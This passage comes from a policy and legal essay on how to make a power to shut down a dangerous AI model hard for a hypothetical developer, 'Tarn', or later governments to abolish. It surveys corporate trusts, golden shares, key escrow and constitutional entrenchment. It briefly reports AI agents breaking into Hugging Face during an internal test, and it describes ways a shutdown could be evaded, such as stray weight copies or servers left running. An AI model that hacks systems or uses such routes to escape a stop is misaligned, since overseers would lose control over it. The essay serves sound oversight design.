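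*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that investors might be able to change the Trust or abolish its powers. A follow-up, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, found the charter then in force somewhat reassuring, because changing its provisions on the Trust required the votes of at least 75 percent of the directors as well as a shareholder supermajority. On a board of five, that meant four votes, so once the Trust had elected three directors, at least two of those three would have had to agree.

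A trust agreement separate from the charter governs the trustees, and Anthropic has not published it. By October 2026, the charter barred anyone from converting the Trust's share into an ordinary one without the Trust's consent, so loops reasons that any way to dissolve the Trust without its consent must be in the unpublished agreement. Outsiders therefore cannot check how hard it would be to dissolve the Trust that way.

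According to thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the prospectus allows the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust. Employees vote on a few special matters through Class E shares, and their votes are almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. That should weaken the financial motive for overruling the trustees, but the voters would still be Anthropic's own staff. If thezvi is right, the Trust's power is revocable by the developer, since the founders and employees are in effect the developer. The Trust is better protected against outside investors, who cannot outvote the founders.

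The Trust has also been slow to use its power. In 2024, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* noted that two trustees had left and the Trust had replaced neither. Kingston, a business ethics professor, quotes Anthropic's announcement that directors appointed by the Trust became a majority in April 2026, almost three years after the Trust began. By October it had a vacancy again. These lapses are small, but they matter because filling seats is the Trust's only real power.

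Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. This protects directors who turn down revenue for safety, but it gives outsiders hardly any power. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a minimum stake can sue over how directors strike this balance. Since 2020, a company has been able to give up the status by an ordinary majority vote, unless its charter requires more. According to HeadTopics, Sarah Kreps, a professor at Cornell University, thinks the real test will come when serving the public becomes costly.

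### OpenAI's safety committee

OpenAI has given a safety body a direct power to halt a release. The company began in 2015 as a charity, and state attorneys general police how charities use their assets. OpenAI therefore needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California not to oppose its plan to restructure its business as a public benefit corporation. Both agreed on 28 October 2025, in return for written undertakings.

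The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26 percent of the company and the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require the company to take safety measures, including halting a model's release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only its mission, not shareholder returns.

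The committee can act much faster than Anthropic's Trust because it needs only one vote of its own, not a new board, but it is less independent. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sat on the Foundation's board and was only an observer on the company's. At the time of the restructuring, the Foundation's other directors, including OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, sat on both boards. Delaware's terms gave the Foundation a year to have at least two directors, including Kolter, who were not on the company's board.

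OpenAI can't abolish the committee's power without notice, because it promised to tell the attorneys general about significant changes in advance. The attorneys general could go to court to enforce OpenAI's undertakings, but they could also agree to relax them. Both are elected, so a developer unhappy with one of them can wait for a successor. But OpenAI would find it easier to keep the undertakings and let the Foundation fill the committee with people who seldom object.

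The committee's power may also be too narrow. The strongest measure in the undertakings is halting a release, and it is less clear whether the committee could stop an internal test or withdraw a model that customers already use. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were running in an internal test, so a power over releases would not have stopped them. Tarn's overseer would also need authority over training, testing and internal use.

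### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it, but it could not make the dismissal last. Its legal power to dismiss him was clear. It was the board of the charity that controlled the business, and no investor had a vote, not even Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion.

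Within days of Altman's dismissal, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. Many stood to make money from a planned sale of employee shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had removed Altman, also signed the letter. Stokel-Walker (2026) recounts in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* that Altman was back four days after his dismissal and that most of the directors who had removed him left.

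The dismissal was reversed without a court challenge. The directors had the power to remove OpenAI's chief executive, but they could not run the company without its staff. The staff's threat to leave for Microsoft was credible because Microsoft had the money, the computers and extensive rights to OpenAI's technology. If they had left, the board would have kept full legal control of OpenAI, but little of the company would have remained.

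This episode is weak evidence about how a safety shutdown would go. The board gave a brief, vague reason and did not claim that a model had done anything dangerous. Stokel-Walker notes that an independent review later found a breakdown in trust, and that people still dispute what happened. Employees who revolted over the loss of their chief executive might have accepted a two-week delay to one model, especially if the board had shown them evidence of danger.

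But the episode is closely relevant to Anthropic's Trust, whose main power is over personnel. If the chief executive refused to halt a release, the Trust's last resort would be to have the board dismiss him, as OpenAI's board did. OpenAI's staff had to threaten to resign to get their way, whereas Anthropic's founders and employees could vote, if thezvi has read the prospectus correctly.

A body with this kind of power could prepare better than OpenAI's board did. It could choose an interim chief executive in advance, agree with the main investors on what evidence would justify a dismissal, and publish as much of that evidence as possible when it acted. It would also be in a stronger position if it could order a narrow stop instead of removing a popular leader. If chips stopped automatically when nobody renewed their licences, the stop would depend even less on the staff.

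### Golden shares

A golden share gives its holder, usually a government, veto rights regardless of the share's value. Britain used such shares in the 1980s to keep some control over companies it was selling to private investors.

The United States obtained a golden share in US Steel in June 2025, when Japan's Nippon Steel bought the company for about $14.9 billion. President Trump could have blocked the purchase on national security grounds but allowed it on condition that the government received a single Class G share. Without the government's consent, US Steel may not move its headquarters from Pittsburgh, transfer production or jobs abroad, or close certain plants before agreed dates. The charter gives the right of consent to Trump while he is president and afterwards to the Treasury and Commerce departments.

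The government soon used the golden share. In September 2025 US Steel planned to stop processing steel at its plant in Granite City, Illinois. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly told the company that Trump would invoke the share, and it dropped the plan. The threat of a veto worked without a formal order or published finding, which made the intervention quick but hard to review.

Suppose Tarn's government held a golden share in the company. The share could let it veto the release of a new model, the publication of weights or their transfer abroad. But a veto only blocks decisions, and Tarn could leave a model running without making one. To switch off a model already in use, the government would also need a right to give orders, which golden shares do not normally include. At Granite City, the government used its golden share to keep a plant running.

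Tarn could not easily strip the share of its rights. Under Delaware law, a company generally needs the consent of a class of shareholders to amend its charter to remove that class's special rights. A merger can avoid this requirement. In 1989 a Delaware court held that a class with a vote on charter amendments had no separate vote on a merger that removed its rights. In *Elliott Associates v. Avatex* (1998), the Delaware Supreme Court reached a different result because the charter also covered changes made "by merger, consolidation or otherwise." If Tarn's charter omitted those words, Tarn might be able to end the government's veto through a merger.

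Tarn would probably find it easier to lobby the government, which can waive its veto at any time without a vote in parliament. A golden share is therefore a strong protection against a developer acting alone, but a weak one if the minister is friendly to the developer.

Courts can remove golden shares too. European Union law protects the free movement of capital between countries, and the EU's Court of Justice has ruled that many golden shares violate this protection by deterring foreign investors. On 4 June 2002 the court ruled against Portugal and France but upheld Belgium's special shares in two energy companies. France's share in the oil company Elf-Aquitaine let the government refuse approval without precise criteria, so investors could not know when it would refuse. Belgium's minister could object only to specific decisions after the company had made them, within strict time limits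 and on stated grounds, and could be taken to court.

In 2003 the court also ruled against Britain's golden share in the airport operator BAA, rejecting Britain's argument that the share was ordinary company law, which any private shareholder could have agreed to. A government that loses such a case can still keep some of its control. After the court ruled in 2007 against the law that protected Volkswagen from takeovers, Germany repealed two of the law's provisions but kept the rule that let the state of Lower Saxony block major decisions with a fifth of the votes. The court accepted the amended law in 2013.

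An AI golden share in Europe would therefore be more likely to survive a legal challenge if it resembled Belgium's. The government would need to say in advance which findings justified a veto, decide quickly and accept court review. The criteria would also make the share harder to abuse, but they would give Tarn's lawyers something to contest.

### Powers coupled with an interest

Tarn could also try to bind itself by authorising an overseer to act in its name, for example by ordering the cloud firms to suspend Tarn's account. Under American agency law, Tarn could normally withdraw that authority, even after promising not to. Tarn might owe damages for breaking the promise, but the overseer could no longer give valid orders.

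The exception is a power "coupled with an interest." The classic case is *Hunt v. Rousmanier's Administrators*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1823. Rousmanier borrowed money from Hunt and gave him a power of attorney to sell Rousmanier's shares in two ships if Rousmanier did not repay the loan. Rousmanier died in debt. Chief Justice John Marshall held that Hunt's power had died with him, because Hunt had an interest only in the money from a sale. If Rousmanier had transferred an interest in the ships themselves, the power would have survived.

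Modern law is less strict. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of the law, calls this a "power given as security." It protects a power that secures the performance of a duty and benefits either the holder or a third person. Delaware has a similar rule for irrevocable proxies, which let one person vote another's shares. The proxy holder needs an interest, but it can be an interest in the company as a whole. In *Haft v. Haft* (1995), a Delaware court accepted a chief executive's interest in keeping his job as sufficient.

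A salaried safety inspector appointed by Tarn would probably not qualify, because the inspector's only connection to Tarn would be an appointment that Tarn could end. A general concern for public safety might not be enough either, since courts have mostly dealt with lenders, buyers and business partners.

A better design would give the overseer a separate right and use the power to protect it. Tarn could contract with an independent trust to stop its model after certain findings, receive something of value in return, and pledge its weights as collateral for the promise. Tarn would then authorise the trust to suspend Tarn's cloud accounts if Tarn broke the promise. The power would secure a real duty, and the wording about third persons suggests that it could benefit the public. No leading case has tested such an arrangement for a safety overseer, so Tarn could still argue that the trust's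 interest was a pretence.

This rule conflicts somewhat with the usual idea of a good overseer. Anthropic wanted trustees with no financial stake, but the law more readily protects a power whose holder has one. A lender with a claim on Tarn's weights would have an irrevocable power but would want Tarn to keep earning. Pledging the weights to secure a safety duty instead of a loan would reduce this conflict, but the arrangement would be less like the cases courts know.

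The power also lasts only as long as the duty it secures, so it would end if Tarn and the trust agreed to cancel the contract. Legal authority doesn't give the trust the account passwords, and Tarn could lock it out and argue about damages later. To prevent this, each cloud firm could promise the trust directly that it would suspend Tarn's service on the trust's instruction. Tarn could not amend that agreement because it would not be a party to it, but it could move to another cloud firm when its own contract expired.

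### Escrow of keys and weights

In an escrow arrangement, a neutral party keeps something and hands it over only under agreed conditions. Software companies often deposit their source code with an escrow agent so that customers can obtain it if the company fails. Putting a model's weights in escrow would keep the model available rather than stop it, but it could make a shutdown safer. If the inspectorate stopped Tarn from operating, an escrow agent could release an earlier, safer version to the hospitals that depend on Tarn for ambulances.

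To stop a model, the agent must hold something Tarn needs. Tarn could encrypt the model's weights and give the agent the key. The agent's system would then send the key to approved servers each time they loaded the model. If the agent withheld the key, the servers could not load the model again. Several agents could share the key under a threshold rule like the one for chip licences, so that no single agent could be bribed or coerced into releasing it.

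Tarn made the weights and had them in readable form at least once, so a single copy on a forgotten backup drive would defeat the arrangement. Nobody can easily prove that a company has deleted every copy of a file. The key also doesn't stop servers that have already loaded the model, which can keep running until somebody restarts them. Secure chips that decrypt the weights internally and regularly request the key again would help with both problems. Even then, Tarn could train a new model outside the arrangement.

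Under an escrow contract, the agent usually follows the parties' joint instructions, so if Tarn and its overseer agree to release the key, the agent has to hand it over. The agent may also hesitate to refuse Tarn if Tarn pays it and can dismiss it. The overseer could pay the agent instead, or require a regulator's consent before the agent is replaced.

### Bankruptcy as a way out

Bankruptcy can free a developer from promises it could not otherwise escape. Under American law, a bankrupt company may "reject" a contract that both sides still have to perform. The other party can claim damages, but it usually has to wait alongside other creditors and may receive only a few cents on the dollar. If Tarn rejected its contract with a safety trust, the trust would have a claim for money, which would not help it stop a model.

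In bankruptcy, a right the company has already transferred is safer than a promise. In *Mission Product Holdings v. Tempnology* (2019), the Supreme Court held that rejecting a contract in bankruptcy breaches it but does not take back rights the company has already granted. A trust with a valid claim on the weights as collateral would therefore be better off than one with only Tarn's promise. In 1988 Congress also gave licensees of a bankrupt company's intellectual property the right to keep using it and to enforce related agreements, including escrow, but this does not help an overseer who wants to shut the software down.

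Filing for bankruptcy also triggers an automatic stay, which stops private parties from taking control of the company's property without the court's permission. A safety trust might have to ask a judge before using its power over Tarn's weights. The law exempts governments that are enforcing safety regulations, so the inspectorate could still act under its statute. A court could also approve a sale of the weights to a buyer that had never agreed to Tarn's commitments. A reorganisation plan could cancel Tarn's existing shares, including a golden share or one like Anthropic's Class T.

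Large developers probably won't file for bankruptcy just to escape a safety contract, but they have enormous financial obligations. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic has committed to about $895.4 billion in purchases and leases, nearly seven times the $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments it had at the end of September. Only $69.8 billion falls due within 12 months, and its revenue is growing quickly. If revenue stalled, though, creditors as well as shareholders might oppose a safety commitment that delayed a profitable model.

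### The White House Accord

Developers agreed to far less in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed in September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord's main terms. Each company agrees to monitor its models during training and deployment and to ensure that they do not hack into systems in unintended ways. An internal team checks that the controls work, and an independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses them. An independent board committee receives the reports and must ensure that the company fixes any problems.

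None of these parties has an explicit right to stop a model. The board committee comes closest, because fixing a problem might require a pause, but the committee is part of the company. The auditor is the only outsider, and it can only assess and report. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord does not create a government-appointed auditor or prescribe a common testing method. A company could therefore choose a lenient auditor and a test that its model would pass.

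The accord covers training as well as deployment, so it is broader than a power over releases. If Tarn signed it, an auditor might discover that the cut-off did not work, which would be useful for the inspectorate to know. But Tarn could dismiss the auditor or leave the accord at any time without permission from a court, a trustee or an attorney general. A company that falsely claimed to comply might face a deception case under consumer-protection law, but the case would not result in the model being switched off.

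The signatories wrote that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops. AP reported in December that the accord was still voluntary and that Trump had encouraged the industry to police itself. If Congress made every term binding, the law would require better information about dangerous models, but Congress would still have to decide who could act on that information when a developer refused to.

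## Protecting the power from later governments

If Congress turned the White House Accord into law and added a power to stop a model, a later Congress could repeal that power. Tarn cannot abolish its inspectorate's power itself, but it can wait for an election, back candidates who find the inspectorate a nuisance, and ask the next government to abolish the power.

Drafters have five main legal tools against this, which run roughly from weakest to strongest:

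| Tool | What a later government needs | A cheaper way around it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary statute | A majority in parliament | Cut the inspectorate's budget |
| Special procedure for repeal | A larger majority or a referendum | Repeal the procedure first, if nothing protects it |
| Independent agency | A majority to abolish it, or proof of misconduct to dismiss its head | Wait for terms to end and appoint friends of Tarn |
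| Constitutional clause | A constitutional amendment | Narrow the definitions that ordinary law supplies |
| Unamendable clause | A new constitution | Amend the list of unamendable clauses |

The ranking is rough because an independent agency solves a different problem from the other tools. Parliament can abolish the agency by an ordinary vote, but until then no minister can dismiss its head for giving an unwelcome order. The AI Kill Switch Act would use only the weakest tool, an ordinary statute. A later Congress could repeal it, and a president could replace a Secretary of Homeland Security who seemed too willing to use the power.

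### Can one legislature bind the next?

A clause in the inspectorate's statute forbidding its repeal would have no effect in Britain or the United States, because one legislature cannot bind its successors. If two statutes conflict, the later one prevails. *Legislative Entrenchment* (Posner and Vermeule, 2002) gives the example of an Ohio statute that "permanently established" the town of Canfield as its county's seat. Ohio later moved the seat, and in 1879 the US Supreme Court held that the earlier law could not prevent the move.

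Point of Order's *Entrenchment Reconsidered (Part II)* (2013) quotes an influential defence of this rule by the law professors John McGinnis and Michael Rappaport. They argue that a statute that stops a future Congress from acting works like a clause of the Constitution, which allows new clauses only through its own amendment procedure. Michael Klarman objects to such statutes on democratic grounds, arguing that present majorities should rule themselves.

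Posner and Vermeule think the rule has no good justification and that legislatures should be free to bind their successors. They first answer the claim that this is impossible. Suppose provision P lets the inspectorate stop Tarn's model, and provision R requires a two-thirds vote to repeal P. A later majority could repeal R by a simple majority vote and then repeal P. A third provision protecting R would have the same weakness, as would any further provision added in the same way. Their solution is a provision, R*, that requires a two-thirds vote to repeal either P or R* itself.

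They also argue that binding a successor can be useful. Lenders may charge a government less interest if it needs a supermajority to repudiate its debts. Legislatures already constrain their successors in other ways, such as by stationing troops abroad that a later government would find hard to bring home. A protected military budget might send the same signal to an adversary and leave the later government better off. *Entrenchment of Ordinary Legislation* (Roberts and Chemerinsky, 2003) defended the traditional rule in reply, and American courts still follow that rule.

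Supporters of a shutdown power should be wary of Posner and Vermeule's proposal, because Tarn could use it too. A government friendly to Tarn might pass a law, by a single vote, that forbade anyone to stop a commercial model and required a two-thirds vote to repeal it. Parliament could guard against this by requiring a two-thirds vote to pass any law that takes two-thirds to repeal, but the inspectorate's supporters would then need two-thirds to protect the shutdown power in the same way.

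Even with a provision like R*, a later legislature could get around the statute without repealing it. Posner and Vermeule give the example of a protected law against bicycles in a park, which the legislature could defeat by redefining "bicycle," ordering the police to concentrate on litter, giving fined cyclists a tax cut, or closing the park and reopening it as a "recreational area." A parliament that wanted to help Tarn could likewise redefine "AI model," tell inspectors to concentrate on small firms, refund Tarn's fines through the tax system, or replace the inspectorate with an advisory office that the protected statute does not mention.

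Posner and Vermeule reply that judges routinely deal with evasion and can look past the wording of a law to its effect. That reply works well against a dishonest definition but less well against a budget cut, since courts seldom tell a parliament how many inspectors to fund.

### The Trethowan case

New South Wales tested a clause designed to prevent its own repeal. In 1929 the state's parliament added section 7A to the constitution. Under that section, the Legislative Council, parliament's appointed upper house, could be abolished only if voters approved in a referendum. Subsection 6 applied the same requirement to any bill to repeal section 7A itself.

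A Labor government under Jack Lang took office in 1930 and wanted to abolish the Council. Both houses passed two bills, one repealing section 7A and the other abolishing the Council. According to a history by the law firm Allens, the Council let the bills through because it believed a referendum would have to follow. Lang then announced he would present the bills for royal assent without a referendum. Arthur Trethowan, a member of the Council, sued with a colleague, and the state's Supreme Court granted an injunction in December 1930. Australia's High Court upheld the injunction by three votes to two.

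The government appealed to the Privy Council in London, arguing that the legislature had no power "to shackle or control its successors." In *Attorney-General for New South Wales v. Trethowan* (1932), the Privy Council ruled against the government because of the Colonial Laws Validity Act of 1865. This British statute let colonial legislatures change their own constitutions, but only in the "manner and form" that the law in force required. Section 7A was part of that law, so neither bill could go to the governor until voters had approved it.

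Without subsection 6, parliament could have repealed section 7A by ordinary law and then abolished the Council. New South Wales had already lost an unprotected safeguard this way. Its 1855 constitution required special majorities for changes to the upper house, but it also let the legislature repeal that requirement by ordinary law, which it did in 1857. The upper house in neighbouring Queensland had no clause like subsection 6 to protect it either, and a Labor government abolished it in 1922, although voters had rejected the idea in a referendum five years earlier.

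Subsection 6 would probably not have been enough by itself. It held because a higher law, the British Act of 1865, made it binding, and the British Parliament could have changed that Act. The only such higher law for the US Congress is the Constitution. Still, section 7A has long protected the Council. Labor tried again to abolish the Council after 1959, but voters rejected the proposal in 1961, and the Council still exists.

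A clause like section 7A would stop Tarn from using a brief parliamentary majority to end the inspectorate's power. Tarn would instead have to persuade voters, many of whom might use its products every day. The Council's conduct in 1930 also shows the inspectorate's allies the risk of relying on such a clause. Council members let through a bill to abolish their own chamber because they trusted the safeguard, and the chamber survived only because of a lawsuit.

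### Constitutional and unamendable clauses

Amending the US Constitution normally takes two-thirds of both houses of Congress and then the approval of 38 of the 50 states. If the Constitution contained a shutdown power, 13 states could therefore block its repeal. But supporters would first need 38 states to add it, and its details would then be hard to change. The AI Kill Switch Act's $100 million threshold, for example, would need regular updating. The sensible course would be to put the power itself in the Constitution and leave definitions to ordinary law, although Tarn's lobbyists could still influence those definitions.

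Some constitutions go further and forbid certain amendments altogether. Germany's, for example, rules out any amendment that would abolish the country's division into states. In *Unconstitutional Constitutional Amendments* (2017), the Israeli constitutional lawyer Yaniv Roznai finds such provisions in 17 percent of the constitutions adopted between 1789 and 1944, and in 54 percent of those adopted from 1989 to 2013.

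Roznai justifies these clauses by distinguishing two powers. The people have the power to make a constitution, and they give a parliament or some other body the smaller, delegated power to amend it. That body may revise the constitution but may not destroy its basic principles, just as a trustee may manage property but not give it away. On this view, an "unamendable" clause binds only the delegate. The people can still replace the whole constitution, and countries do so often enough that these clauses are less permanent than the word "unamendable" suggests.

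As with the problem that subsection 6 solved, a list of provisions that cannot be amended can itself be amended unless it is also protected. Portugal's 1976 constitution listed collective ownership of the main means of production among the principles that no amendment could touch. The list did not protect itself, so parliament was able to amend it in 1989. Roznai argues that courts should treat such a list as protected even where the constitution does not say so, but a drafter would do better to state the protection explicitly.

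An old objection to binding later governments is that the dead should not govern the living. Thomas Jefferson made it in a 1789 letter to James Madison. He calculated from mortality tables that most of the adults alive at any given time would be dead in about 19 years, and concluded that every law should lapse by then. In his reply, which Posner and Vermeule quote in part, Madison predicted that as the expiry date approached and rights based on the old laws were about to end, there would be "the most violent struggles" between people who wanted to renew the laws and people who wanted to change them.

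Jefferson's objection is especially strong against a detailed AI law. Its drafters know very little about the systems of 2046, and a trigger that seems prudent now might shut down something harmless and essential then. But leaving Tarn unconstrained can also bind later generations. If this year's parliament lets Tarn publish the weights of a dangerous model, no later parliament can recall them. These are reasons to make the power itself hard to abolish while leaving its triggers, its holder and the rules for restarting open to ordinary revision.

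### Limits on dismissing officials

If a minister could dismiss the chief inspector for stopping Tarn's model, Tarn would need to win over only the minister. The inspector would know this and might never give the order. Independent agencies address this problem by giving their heads fixed terms and letting the government dismiss them only "for cause," such as neglect or misconduct. Staggered terms also prevent one government from replacing them all at once.

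Congress built dozens of agencies this way, including the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which has five members with seven-year terms. In March 2025 President Trump fired its two Democratic members, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He did not allege misconduct, but told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that he was entitled to fire them, and overruled a 1935 decision that had protected FTC commissioners.

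Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives the executive power to one person, the president. Anyone who exercises part of that power does so on the president's behalf, so the president must be able to dismiss them at will. He found that the FTC exercises executive power when it makes binding rules, decides cases against companies in-house, and sues in the government's name. He also argued that insulating officials from the president tends to leave them dependent on Congress, and that voters then cannot tell whom to blame.

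Justice Sonia Sotomayor called the decision "grievously wrong." Her dissent pointed out that independent agencies date back to 1887 and that the Constitution does not mention removal of this kind, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). Texas Public Radio's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that the ruling in effect ends the requirement that the FTC include members of both parties.

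The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, did better on the same day. In August 2025 Trump had tried to fire Lisa Cook, one of its seven governors, over allegations that she had committed mortgage fraud before joining, which she denies. In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the Supreme Court voted five to four to leave her in office while her lawsuit continues. It held that courts can review whether a president has cause to dismiss a governor, that the threshold for cause is substantial, and that the governor must first receive an explanation of the evidence and a chance to respond, which Trump had not given Cook.

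Roberts also wrote that decision, and he treated the Federal Reserve as a special case because of its history. The First and Second Banks of the United States, which Congress chartered in 1791 and 1816, were also largely free of presidential control.

The protection has not ended the pressure on Cook. The Straits Times' *Trump renews bid to fire Fed's Cook with fresh White House inquiry* reports that in October Trump set up a committee to investigate her and report to him on whether there was cause to dismiss her. Its three members are his chief economic adviser and two of his other appointees. On 17 November Cook's lawyers said she would not attend the committee's hearing and called the committee a façade for a decision already made, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026). By then the White House had moved the hearing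 to 14 December. If Trump dismisses her afterwards, the courts will have to decide how much cause the law requires.

The Second Bank's end also shows that limits on dismissal cannot protect an institution whose charter expires. Private shareholders chose 20 of the bank's 25 directors, so President Andrew Jackson could not take it over by firing people. But its charter had an end date, and when Congress voted to extend the charter in 1832, Jackson vetoed the bill, won re-election, and let it expire. The country did not have another central bank until 1913. An expiry date on the inspectorate's power would satisfy Jefferson, but Tarn would then only need to block a renewal, which is usually easier than winning a repeal.

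### An independent AI shutdown authority in the United States

An American agency that could order Tarn to stop its model would almost certainly exercise executive power as the Supreme Court now understands it. Under the test quoted by the Congressional Research Service, an agency does so when it "executes" a congressional mandate against private parties. The exception for the Federal Reserve will not protect such an agency, because no AI regulator can claim a tradition dating to 1791. A president could therefore dismiss the head of a new AI authority for stopping Tarn, or for refusing to stop one of Tarn's rivals.

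Congress may still be able to protect officials who only investigate and inform, since the court left that question open. An AI inspectorate with protected heads might then test Tarn's cut-off and publish the results, while someone else decided whether to order a stop.

The power could be given to a federal judge, who holds office for life. But a judge can act only when someone brings a case, and the Supreme Court regards deciding whether to sue for the United States as an executive power, so a president could prevent a federal agency from suing. State attorneys general do not answer to the president and could sue under state law until Congress overrode that law. A hospital that an AI agent had attacked might also sue.

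The Congressional Research Service suggests procedural limits on agencies, such as requiring a minimum number of members to be present or more than a bare majority to act. But if a five-member authority needed four members present to order a stop, the president could keep Tarn's model running by dismissing two of them.

An expiring licence, like the ones for chips, would reverse this. If the authority had to vote each month to renew Tarn's licence, dismissing two members would stop the model, and a president who wanted to restart it would have to find replacements the Senate would confirm. But every vacancy, including an accidental one, would put the ambulance service at risk.

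Congress also has to plan for the possibility that courts will strike down limits on the president's power to dismiss officials. When the Supreme Court has found such a limit unconstitutional, it has usually struck out the limit and left the rest of the statute in force. If Congress gave a strong shutdown power to an independent body, a ruling like this might put that power under the president's control. Justice Neil Gorsuch noted in *Slaughter* that Congress might then need a veto-proof majority to take such a power back. Drafters could reduce the risk with a clause that narrows the power if a court strikes down the limit.

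### Why a government would obey its own rules

All five tools assume that people with power will obey a written rule. A president might ignore the court in Cook's case, and Lang might have presented his bills anyway. Social scientists and lawyers have several explanations for why governments usually comply, and each implies that a shutdown power needs defenders who would lose something if it disappeared.

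The economists' classic case is England after 1688. In *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989), Douglass North and Barry Weingast observe that the Stuart kings forced people to lend to them, sometimes failed to repay, and dismissed judges who obstructed them. Lenders therefore lent little and charged high interest. After the revolution of 1688, the king needed Parliament's consent to raise taxes and could no longer dismiss judges at will. Parliament, in which many wealthy lenders had a voice, had also shown that it could replace a king. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, and the interest rate on new long-term loans fell from 14 percent in 1693 to 3 percent in the 1730s.

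On this account, the crown kept its promises because it would soon need to borrow again from people who could punish it. The evidence is weaker than the dates suggest, because Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh found in 2006 that British government borrowing costs stayed high and volatile for decades after the revolution. David Stasavage argued that lenders felt safe mainly when the Whigs, the party many of them belonged to, were in control. In his account, the strength of a rule depends even more on who defends it.

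For a shutdown power, the equivalent of the lenders would be people whose money Tarn or the government regularly needs. Insurers are a plausible example. An insurer that covers hospitals against cyberattacks will pay out less if somebody can stop a rogue agent quickly. If parliament abolished the inspectorate's power, the insurer could raise its prices or refuse to cover anyone who used Tarn's model, and Tarn would lose customers. This is only a possibility at present, because insurers would first have to believe that the power works, and they could judge that only from drills and real cases.

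Weingast argued in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of Law* (1997) that a ruler who breaks the rules can usually survive the opposition of one group but not of several together. So the rules hold only if different groups are ready to resist together, and each group has to guess what the others will do.

Suppose the government plans to ignore the statute and order the inspectorate to leave Tarn alone. Hospitals and banks would each lose 3 units of security. A group that protests loses 1 unit, and the government backs down only if both protest. If the hospitals think the banks will protest with probability *q*, they gain 3*q* units on average by protesting and lose 1, so they should protest only if *q* is greater than 1/3. If each group expects the other to protest, both protest and the government backs down. If each expects the other to stay silent, both stay silent and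 lose 3 units, even though only their expectations are different.

A clear written rule is useful here because everyone can see when the government has broken it. If the law says "The inspectorate shall carry out a public shutdown drill every March", everyone would know by April if the drill had been missed. Under a vaguer rule, such as "The minister must not interfere unduly with the inspectorate", the banks would not know whether the hospitals saw a violation.

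The government could also try to divide the two groups by exempting the banks' systems from the change. The banks would then lose nothing and have no immediate reason to protest, but they might still help the hospitals if they expected to need help in return later. If helping now would secure the hospitals' support then, protesting is worth losing 1 unit when the banks face more than a one-in-three chance of losing 3 units to the next change. These numbers are illustrative, but the example suggests that a shutdown power that protects many industries in the same way is safer than one with separate rules for each.

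Levinson (2011), in *Parchment and Politics*, asks the same question about constitutions in general. The title refers to Madison's worry that limits on government might be only "parchment barriers." Enforcement by courts, the usual answer, doesn't explain why anyone obeys the courts. Levinson argues that constitutional rules and judicial review become entrenched in the same ways as other political arrangements. People coordinate around them, invest in them and organise to defend them, until replacing them would be more trouble than putting up with them.

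By this standard, a shutdown power would be weakest in its first years, before anyone had made arrangements that relied on it. Cloud firms could strengthen it by installing equipment and training staff to carry out a stop. But having spent that money would not give them a reason to defend the power, because repeal would save them the running costs. They would need a continuing benefit. Parliament could provide one by protecting cloud firms from lawsuits when they turned off a customer's machines on the inspectorate's order. If parliament later repealed both the power and that protection, a firm that stopped a dangerous model on its own initiative might have to compensate Tarn for its losses.

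Levinson and Sachs (2015), in *Political Entrenchment and Public Law*, distinguish formal entrenchment, such as a two-thirds rule, from functional entrenchment, which changes political conditions so that repeal becomes unlikely. For example, a party can redraw electoral districts, admit new states whose voters support it, or move a decision to a court or an international body. Courts are suspicious of formal entrenchment by legislatures but tolerate much functional entrenchment. Levinson and Sachs doubt that this difference makes sense, since functional entrenchment can be just as effective and harmful.

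American pensions are the standard example. President Franklin Roosevelt insisted that workers pay into Social Security through a tax on their wages, so that they would feel entitled to their pensions and no later politician could scrap the programme. Congress can still repeal it by an ordinary majority, but tens of millions of people would notice a missing payment. *Superstatutory Entrenchment* (2011) describes a related theory from William Eskridge and John Ferejohn's *A Republic of Statutes*, in which laws that grow out of successful social movements can become entrenched, as can the agencies that carry them out.

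It is harder to build support for a shutdown power than for a pension. When the power works, an attack stops early or never happens, and nobody receives a payment. Mistaken shutdowns are easy to see because they interrupt services that people use. The power would therefore need to come with benefits that people would miss. The same statute might guarantee hospitals a backup dispatch system, funded by a levy on developers, which they would lose if parliament repealed it. Rival developers might also defend the power if each feared that the others would take more risks without it.

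Groups that defend a shutdown law because they benefit from it will protect that benefit, which may not be the shutdown power itself. Cloud firms might fight to keep their protection from lawsuits while letting shutdown drills lapse, and a future parliament could satisfy them by keeping that protection and repealing the rest. The statute could make this harder by protecting firms from lawsuits only if they had passed a shutdown drill within the past year.

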